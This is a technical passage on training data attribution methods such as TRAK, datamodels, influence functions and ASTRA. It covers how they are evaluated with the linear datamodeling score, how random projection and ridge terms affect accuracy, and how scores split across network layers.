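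Park and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data, and trained five models on each. For each test input, they averaged the five models' outputs for each subset, then computed the rank correlation across subsets between these averages and the summed scores. The reported LDS is the average over 2,000 test inputs. This takes 500 training runs, but the same models can be used to evaluate any number of attribution methods.

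A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores. In the ridge example, the half-size subsets are the two single examples. Refitting on the first alone gives a prediction of 0.5, and refitting on the second alone gives 2.0. The shares, the simplified scores and the full scores all rank the second subset higher, so each has a perfect LDS, even though only the full scores give the effects of deletion. A high LDS is good evidence that the scores can rank subsets, but weaker evidence about any individual score.

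Random variation between training runs also limits the LDS. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio of the variance due to training seeds to the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio $\nu$ was 3.43 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With $r$ training runs per subset, an ordinary correlation is divided by $\sqrt{1+\nu/r}$, and a rank correlation shrinks slightly more. At five runs per subset on CIFAR-10, even a method that predicted the average outputs perfectly would therefore score only about 0.75. Because this limit depends on $\nu$, scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI are not directly comparable.

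Vary and colleagues estimate the noise by measuring how much the outputs vary between runs on the same subset, then subtract it from the variance between subsets. Two runs per subset are enough, and their method reproduced a standard five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a small bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave an estimate as accurate as 96 without it.

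### Datamodels

*Datamodels*, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, come close to optimizing the LDS directly. The method trains many models on random subsets of the training data and records each model's output on a test input. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this output from $n$ indicators, each showing whether one training example was in the subset. The coefficients are the data scores, and an $\ell_1$ penalty sets many of them to zero.

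Datamodels don't use gradients, so they need no linearization and no assumption that training reaches a minimum. But they require many training runs. Park and colleagues used up to 60,000 models for CIFAR-2 and 300,000 for CIFAR-10. They treat datamodels as an "oracle" that is accurate but usually takes too much compute to be practical.

### The results in 2023

This table gives the LDS of four methods in Park and colleagues' original comparison, with the number of trained models each one used:

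| Dataset | TRAK | Influence functions | TracIn | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | – | 0.056 (100) | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.056 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.114 (1) | 0.077 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.037 (20) | 0.008 (1) | 0.145 (30,000) |

On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes on one GPU and datamodels took 2,500 minutes. On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days and datamodels took about one year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes TRAK as matching datamodels with much less compute. That is fair for the amounts of compute in the table, but datamodels can outperform TRAK when they have many more training runs.

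The comparison with influence functions is less informative. Park and colleagues computed them for the last layer only, using an iterative method to approximate the inverse. When they included more layers, the method diverged or ran out of memory. TRAK is itself close to an influence function with a projected Gauss-Newton matrix, so the gap is better evidence against that implementation than against influence functions in general.

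The LDS is also a poor measure of agreement on individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the nonzero datamodel scores was only 0.26, even with 100 models. For TracIn and the influence functions, it was 0.03 or below.

### Which parts of the method matter

Park and colleagues changed one or two parts of TRAK at a time and measured the LDS on CIFAR-2 with $k=2{,}000$:

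| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| Simplified formula | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With $R$ and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| With $R$ only | 0.403 |
| $Q$ multiplied in before averaging | 0.416 |
| Without $Q$ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most by far. Without it, TRAK is a plain gradient inner product times $1-p_i$, and its LDS equals TracIn's in the previous table. Including $R$ makes TRAK worse, which is more surprising because the derivation requires it. $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero for examples that a network has learned confidently, so relatively few examples may determine the matrix.

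Using gradients from the whole network also makes TRAK more accurate. With 100 models, replacing these gradients with last-layer features lowered the LDS from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. This supports the earlier evidence that last-layer scores miss much of the effect training examples have on the model.

Training the $M$ networks takes the most computation, which can be reduced by using several checkpoints from each training run or by stopping training early. A hundred checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. In a separate test with 100 models and a smaller projection, stopping after 10 epochs instead of 25 lowered the LDS from 0.308 to 0.265. Using several checkpoints saves much more computation for a similar drop in LDS.

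The order of averaging also matters. Averaging the networks' tangent kernels first and then computing one set of scores gave an LDS of only 0.120 on CIFAR-2, so it is better to compute scores for each network before combining them.

### Deleting the examples that TRAK finds

Most users want to know whether the highest-scoring examples matter, which randomly chosen subsets don't test. To test this, Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores for a given image and caption, less than 0.5% of the data. After retraining, the normalized similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the given pair according to CLIP reduced that similarity by 0.11, and removing those chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

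A second experiment used mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on about 1.5 million short texts annotated with the facts they express. The output function was the sum of the log-odds over the masked words. For facts the model had learned from this data, BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was better than TRAK at finding the texts that express them. On a scale where 1 means such a text always ranks first, BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

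Deletion gave the opposite result. Park and colleagues selected 50 facts that the model had learned, removed the highest-scoring texts for each, and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on these facts fell by 34% when they removed the texts TRAK ranked highest and by 10% when they used BM25's ranking. Removing every text annotated as expressing one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%. A model can apparently learn a fact without a text that states it, for instance by combining other facts or by learning that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian and applying the same pattern to Korea. Data attribution is therefore better than search for finding out why a model makes a statement, although search is better for finding a source that supports it.

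### More accurate inverse-curvature products

Influence functions have improved considerably since 2023. Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models using *EK-FAC*, which approximates each layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix with a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while the smaller matrices have a million each. EK-FAC keeps all of the layer's gradient coordinates, but its assumptions hold only approximately, and more computation doesn't make it more accurate.

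Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, use EK-FAC as a starting point. Their method, ASTRA, looks for the vector $v$ that solves $(G+\lambda I)v=g(x)$, because its inner product with a training example's loss gradient gives that example's influence. It repeats the update

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha\,P^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)v-g(x)\big],$$

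where $P$ is the damped EK-FAC matrix and $\alpha$ is a step size. The bracket is the remaining error, which the method estimates from small batches of data. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

In the ridge example, keeping only the diagonal entries of the curvature matrix, 3 and 2, changes the scores from the correct 0 and 0.60 to 0.07 and 0.80. If we use this diagonal matrix as $P$, the next two updates give 0 and 0.50, then 0.01 and 0.63, and the scores converge to the correct values.

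In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA's updates usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings with a single network, and averaging over several networks often raised it to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA averaged over several networks reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutions, which probably explains much of that gap. ASTRA also did better than TRAK and TracIn in most settings.

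Wang and colleagues also suggest why older influence functions performed poorly. Stopping an ordinary iterative solver after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, that adds 0.1, which suppresses directions of low curvature. In their tests on images of digits and clothing, removing those directions clearly lowered the LDS. This explanation fits Park and colleagues' earlier observation that more iterations significantly improved their influence-function baseline.

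TRAK is therefore no longer the most accurate gradient-based method in such tests. Its remaining advantage is that it needs less computation for each new test input. Once the projected training gradients are stored, scoring all examples for a new input takes one gradient and some matrix multiplication per network. ASTRA needs a few hundred iterations for each test input, and finding the most influential examples for that input also requires the gradients of the whole training set. TRAK is still reasonable for someone with thousands of test inputs and a model that takes little computation to retrain. For a few important outputs, the more accurate inverse is probably worth the extra computation.

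Published LDS figures for TRAK don't transfer well between setups. *Traceprop* (2026) gives an LDS of 0.029 for TRAK with five checkpoints on CIFAR-2, whereas Park and colleagues reported 0.203 with five models. Vary and colleagues found that scores from single-model TRAK vary more between runs than those of the other methods they tested. They also show how to use a small number of models to predict the benefit of averaging over more, which could help users avoid training a large ensemble for little gain. Users with enough compute to retrain some models should measure the LDS on their own task instead of relying on a published figure.

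### Language models

TRAK depends on averaging over several models. With a single model, its LDS on CIFAR-2 was only 0.096. This dependence is a serious problem for large language models, since few developers can pretrain one several times on different halves of the data. Methods for language models have therefore mostly kept the projected gradients and the inverse curvature matrix but dropped the ensemble of retrained models.

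Besides EK-FAC, Li and colleagues name LoGRA, which projects gradients more efficiently, and TrackStar, which combines normalized gradients with an approximate curvature matrix. Kronfluence is a public package for EK-FAC, and Bergson is a more general library for data attribution.

The evidence from retraining covers much smaller models. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) 20 times on each of 400 subsets of WikiText-2. EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464, even though they left out the word embeddings. That is a good result for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how well EK-FAC would predict the effect of removing documents from a much larger model's pretraining data.

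Li and colleagues found that the choice of parameters also matters for generative models. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion and computed the LDS separately for the gradients of 128 groups of parameters. Some groups predicted the effects of the training data much better than others, so they learned a weight for each group. Because they had no correct scores to learn from, they used the examples that an existing method ranked highest as provisional answers and adjusted the weights to make those examples stand out more. This improved accuracy on both image and text generation, but the method depends on the initial ranking being at least roughly right.

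The top of TRAK's ranking is also its most trustworthy part. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that TRAK's approximations can get the exact order of the training examples wrong while still separating strong influences from weak ones.

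## How much error projection and the other steps of TRAK add

TRAK compresses each gradient from millions of entries to a few thousand random combinations of them. Park and colleagues justify this with the *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. For $n$ points, a random projection to roughly $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates very probably keeps every pairwise distance within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, and it preserves inner products about as accurately. But a TRAK score has an inverted matrix between the two gradients, and the projection changes that matrix too.

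### Why preserving inner products isn't enough

An example's *self-score* is $g_i^\top(J^\top J)^{-1}g_i$, its score for its own output before TRAK multiplies by $1-p_i$. (If $J^\top J$ is singular, the inverse covers only the directions that the training gradients span.) If 50,000 training examples have linearly independent gradients, as is normal when a network has far more parameters than examples, every self-score is exactly 1.

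Projecting the gradients to 10,000 coordinates changes a typical inner product by only about 1% of the product of the two lengths, as the lemma implies. But the self-scores now add up to 10,000, the rank of the projected matrix, so their average falls from 1 to 0.2. Inversion divides each direction by its curvature, so small errors in low-curvature directions become large.

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows when projection preserves influence scores. Without a ridge term, projection preserves all scores between gradients in the span of the training gradients if it maps no nonzero vector in that span to zero. This requires at least as many projected coordinates as the rank of the curvature matrix, and a Gaussian projection with that many succeeds with probability one. With fewer, the projection maps some nonzero gradient in the span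 to zero. That gradient's score with itself drops from a positive number to zero, so no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients.

In large networks the rank is usually about $n$, so exact preservation would take about 50,000 coordinates for CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues used 20,000, and their formula can't use more than $n$ because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ would be singular. I doubt exact preservation would be worth having anyway. With linearly independent gradients, the unprojected formula gives every training example a score of 0 for every other training example's output, however similar the two are. A ridge term removes this problem and makes projection much easier.

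### The effective dimension

Let $F$ be the curvature matrix, with nonzero eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_r$. Its *effective dimension* for a ridge term $\lambda$ is

$$d_\lambda=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}.$$

A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above $\lambda$, and hardly at all if its curvature is far below. For an invented matrix with five eigenvalues, the terms are:

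| Eigenvalue | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Effective dimension** | **4.40** | **2.50** | **0.60** |

The rank is 5 in every column. If we add 1,000 more eigenvalues of 0.0001, the rank rises to 1,005, but the effective dimension at $\lambda=0.1$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.5. At $\lambda=0.001$, the effective dimension rises from 4.4 to 95.

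Hu and colleagues prove that with a ridge term, a projection dimension of order $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, plus a small term for the probability of failure, is enough. The proof compares $F+\lambda I$ before and after projection. In a direction where the curvature is far below $\lambda$, both matrices are close to $\lambda$, so even a large relative error in $F$ barely affects the inverse. They also show that for some matrices, a Gaussian projection with fewer than order $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates fails with constant probability.

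The guarantee is weaker than a bound on relative error. It bounds the error by $\varepsilon\sqrt{s(g)\,s(g')}$, where $s$ is the self-score without the ridge term. For example, a gradient of length 0.1 along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 has a self-score of 1 without the ridge term and about 0.09 with $\lambda=0.1$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would allow an error of 0.1, which is slightly larger than the score with the ridge term.

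In experiments with a logistic regression and two neural networks, each trained on 5,000 examples, the eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension could be far below the rank. The 95th percentile of the error began to fall once the projection dimension was about as large as $d_\lambda$. Hu and colleagues recommend a projection dimension of 10 to 100 times $d_\lambda$ to get close to the best attainable LDS. For an effective dimension of 200, that is 2,000 to 20,000 coordinates, and the upper end is four times the number of training examples in these experiments.

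### The ridge term and the projection dimension interact

Park and colleagues noticed that TRAK's LDS first rises and then falls as the projection dimension grows, and suggested that a small projection has a regularizing effect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, attribute the fall to a poorly tuned ridge term. With a projection dimension of 8,192 and little regularization, TRAK performed badly. Once they tuned the ridge term, the LDS rose with the dimension. It also became more sensitive to the ridge term as the dimension grew, probably because the projected matrix gets closer to singular.

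The scale of the random matrix can make such comparisons misleading. If its entries have variance 1, as in Park and colleagues' formula, doubling the projection dimension $k$ halves the effective strength of a fixed ridge term. Hu and colleagues prevent this by dividing the entries by $\sqrt k$. Their $F$ is also an average over training examples, whereas TRAK's $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a sum, so the same $\lambda$ is $n$ times weaker relative to TRAK's matrix.

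A large ridge term makes the projection more accurate but can make the scores worse, because it suppresses low-curvature directions that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found help predict the results of retraining. Hu and colleagues measure projection error against the score that already includes the ridge term, which is the only reason their theory allows a projection to lose these directions. In their experiments, the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate $\lambda$, while the projection error was lower at larger values.

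Tuning $\lambda$ by LDS requires retrained models. Wang, Deng and colleagues offer a rule that doesn't. For a test gradient $g(x)$, compute

$$t_j=g(x)^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-j}F\,g(x)\quad(j=1,2,3),\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},$$

and choose the $\lambda$ for which the average of $\xi$ over some test inputs is closest to 0.5. The same calculation works with projected gradients. The value of $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 when the ridge term is so large that differences in curvature no longer matter. Consider the five-eigenvalue matrix and a test gradient whose squared component along each eigenvector equals the eigenvalue. For the three ridge terms in the table, $\xi$ is 0.08, 0.42 and 0.99, so the rule picks $\lambda=0.1$.

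The theory behind the rule is incomplete. It gives a sufficient condition for the LDS to rise with $\lambda$, but $\xi$ is only one side of that condition, and computing the other side requires retraining. The threshold of 0.5 comes from experiments, in which 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. Across six settings, from logistic regression on digits to a model that generates music, the rule generally gave a much higher LDS than no ridge term, often close to the best value. It worked for both TRAK and ordinary influence functions. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues was less reliable.

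### Factorized projections

For very large models, even the random projection takes a lot of computation. LoGRA reduces this by multiplying each layer's gradient matrix by a smaller matrix on each side. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Two random 100 × 1,000 matrices, with 200,000 entries in total, can shrink it to 100 × 100. An ordinary projection from a million entries to 10,000 would need a matrix with 10 billion entries.

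This design fits curvature approximations that also split into an input factor and an output factor. Hu and colleagues show that without a ridge term, each side needs at least as many coordinates as the rank of its factor. With a ridge term, the number of coordinates each side needs is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the effective dimension of its factor, at a suitably rescaled $\lambda$. The total is the product of the two, so it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, and halving the error takes 16 times as many coordinates, compared with 4 times for an ordinary projection. The savings can still be useful if moderate accuracy is enough. The theory doesn't yet cover EK-FAC, whose corrected eigenvalues break the product structure.

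### Leakage from unfamiliar test gradients

The results so far assume that both gradients lie in the span of the training gradients. A new test input's gradient usually has a part outside that span. This part doesn't affect the exact score, with or without a ridge term, but projection can mix it with the part inside the span.

Suppose two training gradients are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the test gradient is $(0,0,1)$. Both training examples have an exact score of 0. A projection that adds the third coordinate to the first and keeps the second maps the test gradient to $(1,0)$, the same as the first training gradient. This raises the first example's score from 0 to 1.

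Hu and colleagues call this *leakage* and bound it, but the bound requires a projection dimension that grows with the rank rather than the effective dimension. The bound also grows as $1/\lambda^2$ when the ridge term $\lambda$ is small. With a largest eigenvalue of 10 and $\lambda=0.1$, it is about $2{,}000\varepsilon$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is too loose to help in practice. The measured errors are more encouraging, because they fell quickly as the projection dimension grew, even with held-out test examples included. The required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of test inputs, so scoring many of them adds little to it.

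### Errors from linearization, the Newton step and projection

Hu and colleagues compare projected scores with unprojected ones. Tong and colleagues instead compare TRAK's scores with the effect of deleting an example and retraining, and measure the error that each step adds. They analyze the full formula, including the leverage denominator that TRAK normally drops.

Their main theorems assume fewer parameters than examples, $d<n$, and a curvature matrix without extremely flat directions. They also assume that the data come from a model of the same form, with a true parameter vector of length $B$. They study two extremes. A "strong" influence is that of a training example on its own output, and a "weak" one is its influence on an unrelated test input. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

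| Quantity | Strong influence | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of deletion | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from linearization | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from the Newton step | $B^2/n^{3/2}$ | $B/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after projection | $(B^2/n)\cdot k/d$ | $(B/n)\cdot\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The Newton step adds little error, about $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the influence. The linearization error is as large as the influence, and more data doesn't reduce it relative to the influence. But strong influences are $B$ times larger than weak ones, and linearization preserves that gap.

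Projection can close the gap between strong and weak scores. Strong scores shrink by a factor of $k/d$, for the same reason that the average self-score fell to 0.2 earlier, while weak scores shrink only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $B=100$, $n$ is one million and all the constants are 1, the true influences are 0.01 and 0.0001. With $k/d=0.01$, the scores are 0.0001 and 0.00001, so the gap narrows from a factor of 100 to 10. With $k/d=0.0001$, both scores are 0.000001, so they no longer separate the strong influence from the weak one. To keep the gap, $k$ must be much larger than $d/B^2$. This condition is hard to check for a real network, which has no known true parameter vector.

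Averaging over $M$ independently trained and projected models shrinks the random part of the weak scores by a further factor of $\sqrt M$, so it is enough for $Mk$ to be much larger than $d/B^2$. The strong scores remain too small by a factor of $k/d$ however many models are averaged. TRAK averages $Q$ separately, which adds another bias that doesn't disappear with more models, although it leaves the gap between strong and weak scores intact. Soft-thresholding can widen this gap by setting the weak scores to zero.

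### A simulation and a check on CIFAR-10

Tong and colleagues simulated a classifier with three classes, 100 features and 200 parameters. They measured 100 strong and 1,000 weak influences, then divided the 5th percentile of the strong ones by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means that nearly all strong influences are larger than nearly all weak ones.

| Version | Strong, 5th percentile | Weak, 95th percentile | Ratio |
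|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, $k=0.75d$ | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, $k=0.5d$ | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, $k=0.25d$ | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, $k=0.1d$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearization inflated these influences by 60 to 80%. A short calculation suggests that this happened because the linearized loss has too little curvature. The classifier's logits are linear in its parameters, but the log-odds of the correct class are not when there are more than two classes. If each class has a probability of 1/3 and the labels occur at those rates, the linearized loss has, on average, exactly half the curvature of the real loss, so the estimated influences double. The error depends on the predicted probabilities, so no single correction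 factor will fix it.

Projection then shrank the scores much as the theory predicts. As $k$ fell from $0.5d$ to $0.25d$, the strong percentile dropped by about half and the weak one by about a third. At $k=0.1d$ the two groups overlapped heavily, although the largest strong scores were still well above the largest weak ones.

The check on CIFAR-10 used a simple model, a logistic regression on 200 random combinations of pixels, with 1,800 parameters and a test accuracy of 39%. For each of 100 test images, Tong and colleagues ranked 100 training images by influence and compared the rankings with the true ones:

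| Version | Top image correct | Top three in the right order | Overlap of top 10 | Overlap of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After linearization | 74% | 24% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Projected, $k=1{,}350$ | 68% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Projected, $k=900$ | 44% | 8% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Projected, $k=450$ | 26% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.59 |

A random ranking would have an overlap of 0.10 for the top 10 and 0.50 for the top 50. At $k=450$, the overlap is still more than three times chance for the top 10, but barely above chance for the top 50. No version got the exact order of the top 10 right, and at $k=450$ even the highest-ranked image was wrong for about three quarters of the test images.

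### When there are more parameters than examples

TRAK is usually applied to models with far more parameters than training examples, a case outside Tong and colleagues' main theorems. Projecting the gradients of a 10-million-parameter network to 20,000 coordinates cuts the dimension by more than 99%, and by their formula this should nearly destroy the strong scores. But with 50,000 examples, the gradients span at most 50,000 dimensions. If they span all 50,000 and there is no ridge term, projection multiplies the self-scores by 0.4 on average (20,000/50,000), which is much milder shrinkage.

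Tong and colleagues outline an extension to this case with a ridge term and expect the $k/d$ shrinkage to persist. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, the number of parameters doesn't matter. The two differ because Tong and colleagues project the ridge term together with the curvature matrix, whereas Hu and colleagues add $\lambda I$ after projecting. With the same scaling of the random matrix, projecting the ridge term makes it about $d/k$ times stronger, which is a factor of 1,000 for 10 million parameters and 10,000 coordinates. When implementing TRAK with a ridge term, it is better to add the term after the projection.

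### Choosing the settings and reading the scores

Hu and colleagues suggest first fixing a large projection dimension and finding the ridge term with the highest LDS on a small validation set. They then suggest computing the effective dimension for that ridge term and using at least 10 times as many coordinates. Without retrained models, the rule based on $\xi$ can replace the first step. For a few thousand examples, the eigenvalues in $d_\lambda$ are easy to compute from the example-side matrix $JJ^\top$. Changing only the projection dimension or only the ridge term is risky, because a projection dimension that looks too large may just need a stronger ridge term.

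Repeating the calculation with a second random projection is also useful. If the top examples change, the projection dimension is too small or the leading scores are too close to rank. Agreement between the two runs is weaker evidence, because both have the same linearization errors.

The scores are best suited to producing a short list of candidates. Even with a large projection, these results give little support for the exact order within the list or for statements such as "this example matters twice as much as that one". If the size of an effect matters, as when deciding how much to pay the owners of training data, it is better to measure it by deleting the leading candidates and retraining the model.

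## Splitting scores by training example and by component

The data scores in the last few sections are sums over all of a network's parameters. They can show that a training example mattered for an output, but not whether it acted through the embeddings, an attention head or the last layer. Keeping a separate sum for each component also shows which components the example acted through.

### Block scores

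Divide the parameters into groups that don't overlap, and write $g_b(x)$ for the part of the gradient that belongs to group $b$. A plain gradient inner product then splits exactly:

$$g(x)^\top g(x_i)=\sum_b g_b(x)^\top g_b(x_i).$$

Each block of the contribution table is a training example's contribution through one layer, head or neuron. It equals the gradient inner product over that component's parameters, multiplied by the example's coefficient. An example's blocks add up to its data score. Checking this total takes almost no computation and catches many programming errors.

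The most likely error in splitting a score by component is counting a weight twice. A weight that connects two neurons is an output weight of one and an input weight of the other, so it should belong only to the neuron it feeds into. For an attention head, the group consists of that head's slices of the query, key, value and output matrices. Normalizing each block by its own gradient lengths can also make the total wrong, because each layer then gets a score between −1 and 1, and the sum over 24 layers could be as high as 24. If every block is instead divided by the lengths of the two whole gradients, the blocks add up to the cosine.

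### A full inverse mixes the blocks

Influence functions put an inverse curvature matrix $M$ between the two gradients. If $M$ is block-diagonal, meaning that its entries linking different groups are all zero, the score still splits into one term per group. Otherwise it has a term for every pair of groups:

$$g(x)^\top M\,g(x_i)=\sum_a\sum_b g_a(x)^\top M_{ab}\,g_b(x_i).$$

For 24 layers, that means 24 terms within layers and 552 terms between them.

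The ridge example shows the difficulty. The second training example has the gradient $(1,1)$ and a shortfall of 0.6, and the test gradient is $(1,2)$. The simplified influence score of 0.60 consists of four terms:

| | Training gradient, weight 1 | Training gradient, weight 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gradient, weight 1 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Test gradient, weight 2 | −0.24 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
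| Sum | 0 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Each row sum is the part of the change in output that comes from the movement of one weight. Each column sum is the effect of the example's push on one weight, after the other weight has responded. Pushing weight 1 up raises the output by 0.24 directly, but weight 2 falls in response and cancels the gain. Weight 1 therefore scores 0.12 by row sum and 0 by column sum. Both methods are legitimate, so anyone reporting layer scores from a full inverse should specify which they used.

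Setting the curvature between groups to zero removes the ambiguity but changes the total score. In the example, the two weights then score 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8 instead of 0.6. Each group's score now estimates the effect of refitting only that group while all other parameters stay fixed.

EK-FAC approximates the Hessian as block-diagonal, ignoring interactions between layers. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) uses the same approximation, but incorrectly implies that cross-entropy makes the Hessian block-diagonal. It is hard to isolate how much accuracy this approximation loses in large networks. For instance, ASTRA improves on EK-FAC by correcting this approximation and several others at once.

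In TRAK, each projected coordinate combines gradients from every layer. We can still get layer scores that add up to the TRAK score by projecting the test gradient one layer at a time, using that layer's rows of the random matrix. These scores correspond to the row sums above, with some random leakage between layers. Projecting and storing each layer's gradient separately, as LoGRA does, avoids the leakage.

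### Which layers to use in language models

Grosse and colleagues reported scores by layer in their 2023 study, since EK-FAC treats the layers as separate blocks. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the network, but the top-scoring texts differed by layer. For the lowest and highest layers, they tended to share wording with the model's output, and for the middle layers they more often shared its theme.

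Computing gradients for every layer takes a lot of memory, so people often use only a few layers. Yeh and colleagues, who produced the evidence for word embeddings described earlier, explained it by cancellation. They measured cancellation in a group of weights by adding up the lengths of all training examples' gradients for those weights and dividing by how far the weights moved. A high ratio means that the examples' gradients mostly cancelled out.

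Bias parameters were an extreme case. The small news classifier had only 102 of them among about 21,000 parameters outside the embeddings. Their gradients had a larger total length than those of the weights, yet the biases moved only about a sixth as far. When TracIn included the biases, deleting the top-scoring examples lowered the prediction by 0.036 on average. Leaving them out increased the average fall to 0.065. The fall was 0.077 using only the first layer and 0.016 using only the last. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the biases, and using only the first layer instead of all layers added little.

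Vitel and Chhabra repeated the comparison on larger models, up to Mistral 7B. They added noise to the training data for eight standard language tasks and fine-tuned the models. Then they scored the training examples separately with the embeddings, each of four groups of attention layers, and the classification head. For each set of scores, they removed the lowest-scoring 30% of the data and retrained, using ten random seeds.

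The classification head was usually the worst choice, as in the earlier study, but the embeddings were rarely the best. Early and middle attention layers generally worked better, and on Mistral 7B the best layers beat the worst by 10–15% in test accuracy. But on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, the best result came from the last quarter of the attention layers. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method did better than removing examples at random.

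Cancellation didn't explain these results. The embeddings had the lowest ratios, but across layers the ratio correlated only weakly with accuracy after filtering (between −0.3 and 0.3). Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding a weight with high cancellation can increase the gap between the scores of a noisy example and a clean one.

The method of combining scores mattered about as much as the choice of layer. Averaging lets a few large scores dominate. For each validation example and layer, the paper's voting method instead assigns $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring training example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on. With voting, TracIn on Mistral 7B's classification head rose from rank 12 to a tie for first place, so the head's gradients evidently contained useful information that averaging had hidden. But voting made the cosine method worse, and votes don't add up to a predicted change in output.

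Yeh and colleagues deleted the examples that mattered most for one prediction, whereas Vitel and Chhabra removed noisy examples to improve overall accuracy. Neither study used the LDS. Someone cleaning a dataset has some reason to start with early and middle attention layers, but this is weak evidence about which layers best explain an individual output.

### Learning a weight for each group

Instead of choosing layers by hand, Li and colleagues learn how much weight to give each one. Let $K$ be the matrix between the gradients, which is the identity for TracIn and an inverse for TRAK. Their score is

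$$\sum_j w_j\;g_j(x)^\top\big[K\,g(x_i)\big]_j ,\qquad w_j\ge0.$$

This weights each row sum in the table above. Li and colleagues apply the weights only to the test gradient, because $K\,g(x_i)$ can then be computed once for each training example and stored.

The learned weights maximize the average of the top $k$ scores divided by the norm of all the scores, which makes the top-ranked examples stand out. Suppose one layer gives four training examples the scores $(4,0,0,0)$ and another gives $(1,1,-1,1)$. With $k=1$, the ratio is $4/4=1$ for the first layer and $1/2$ for the second, so learning shifts weight to the first. Layers that single out a few examples get more weight, so a layer would also get more weight if it always singled out the same few outliers. Learning usually takes under a minute because each group's contribution can be computed in advance.

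Li and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and on GPT-2 small trained from scratch on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Method | LDS, unweighted | LDS, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 small | TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 |
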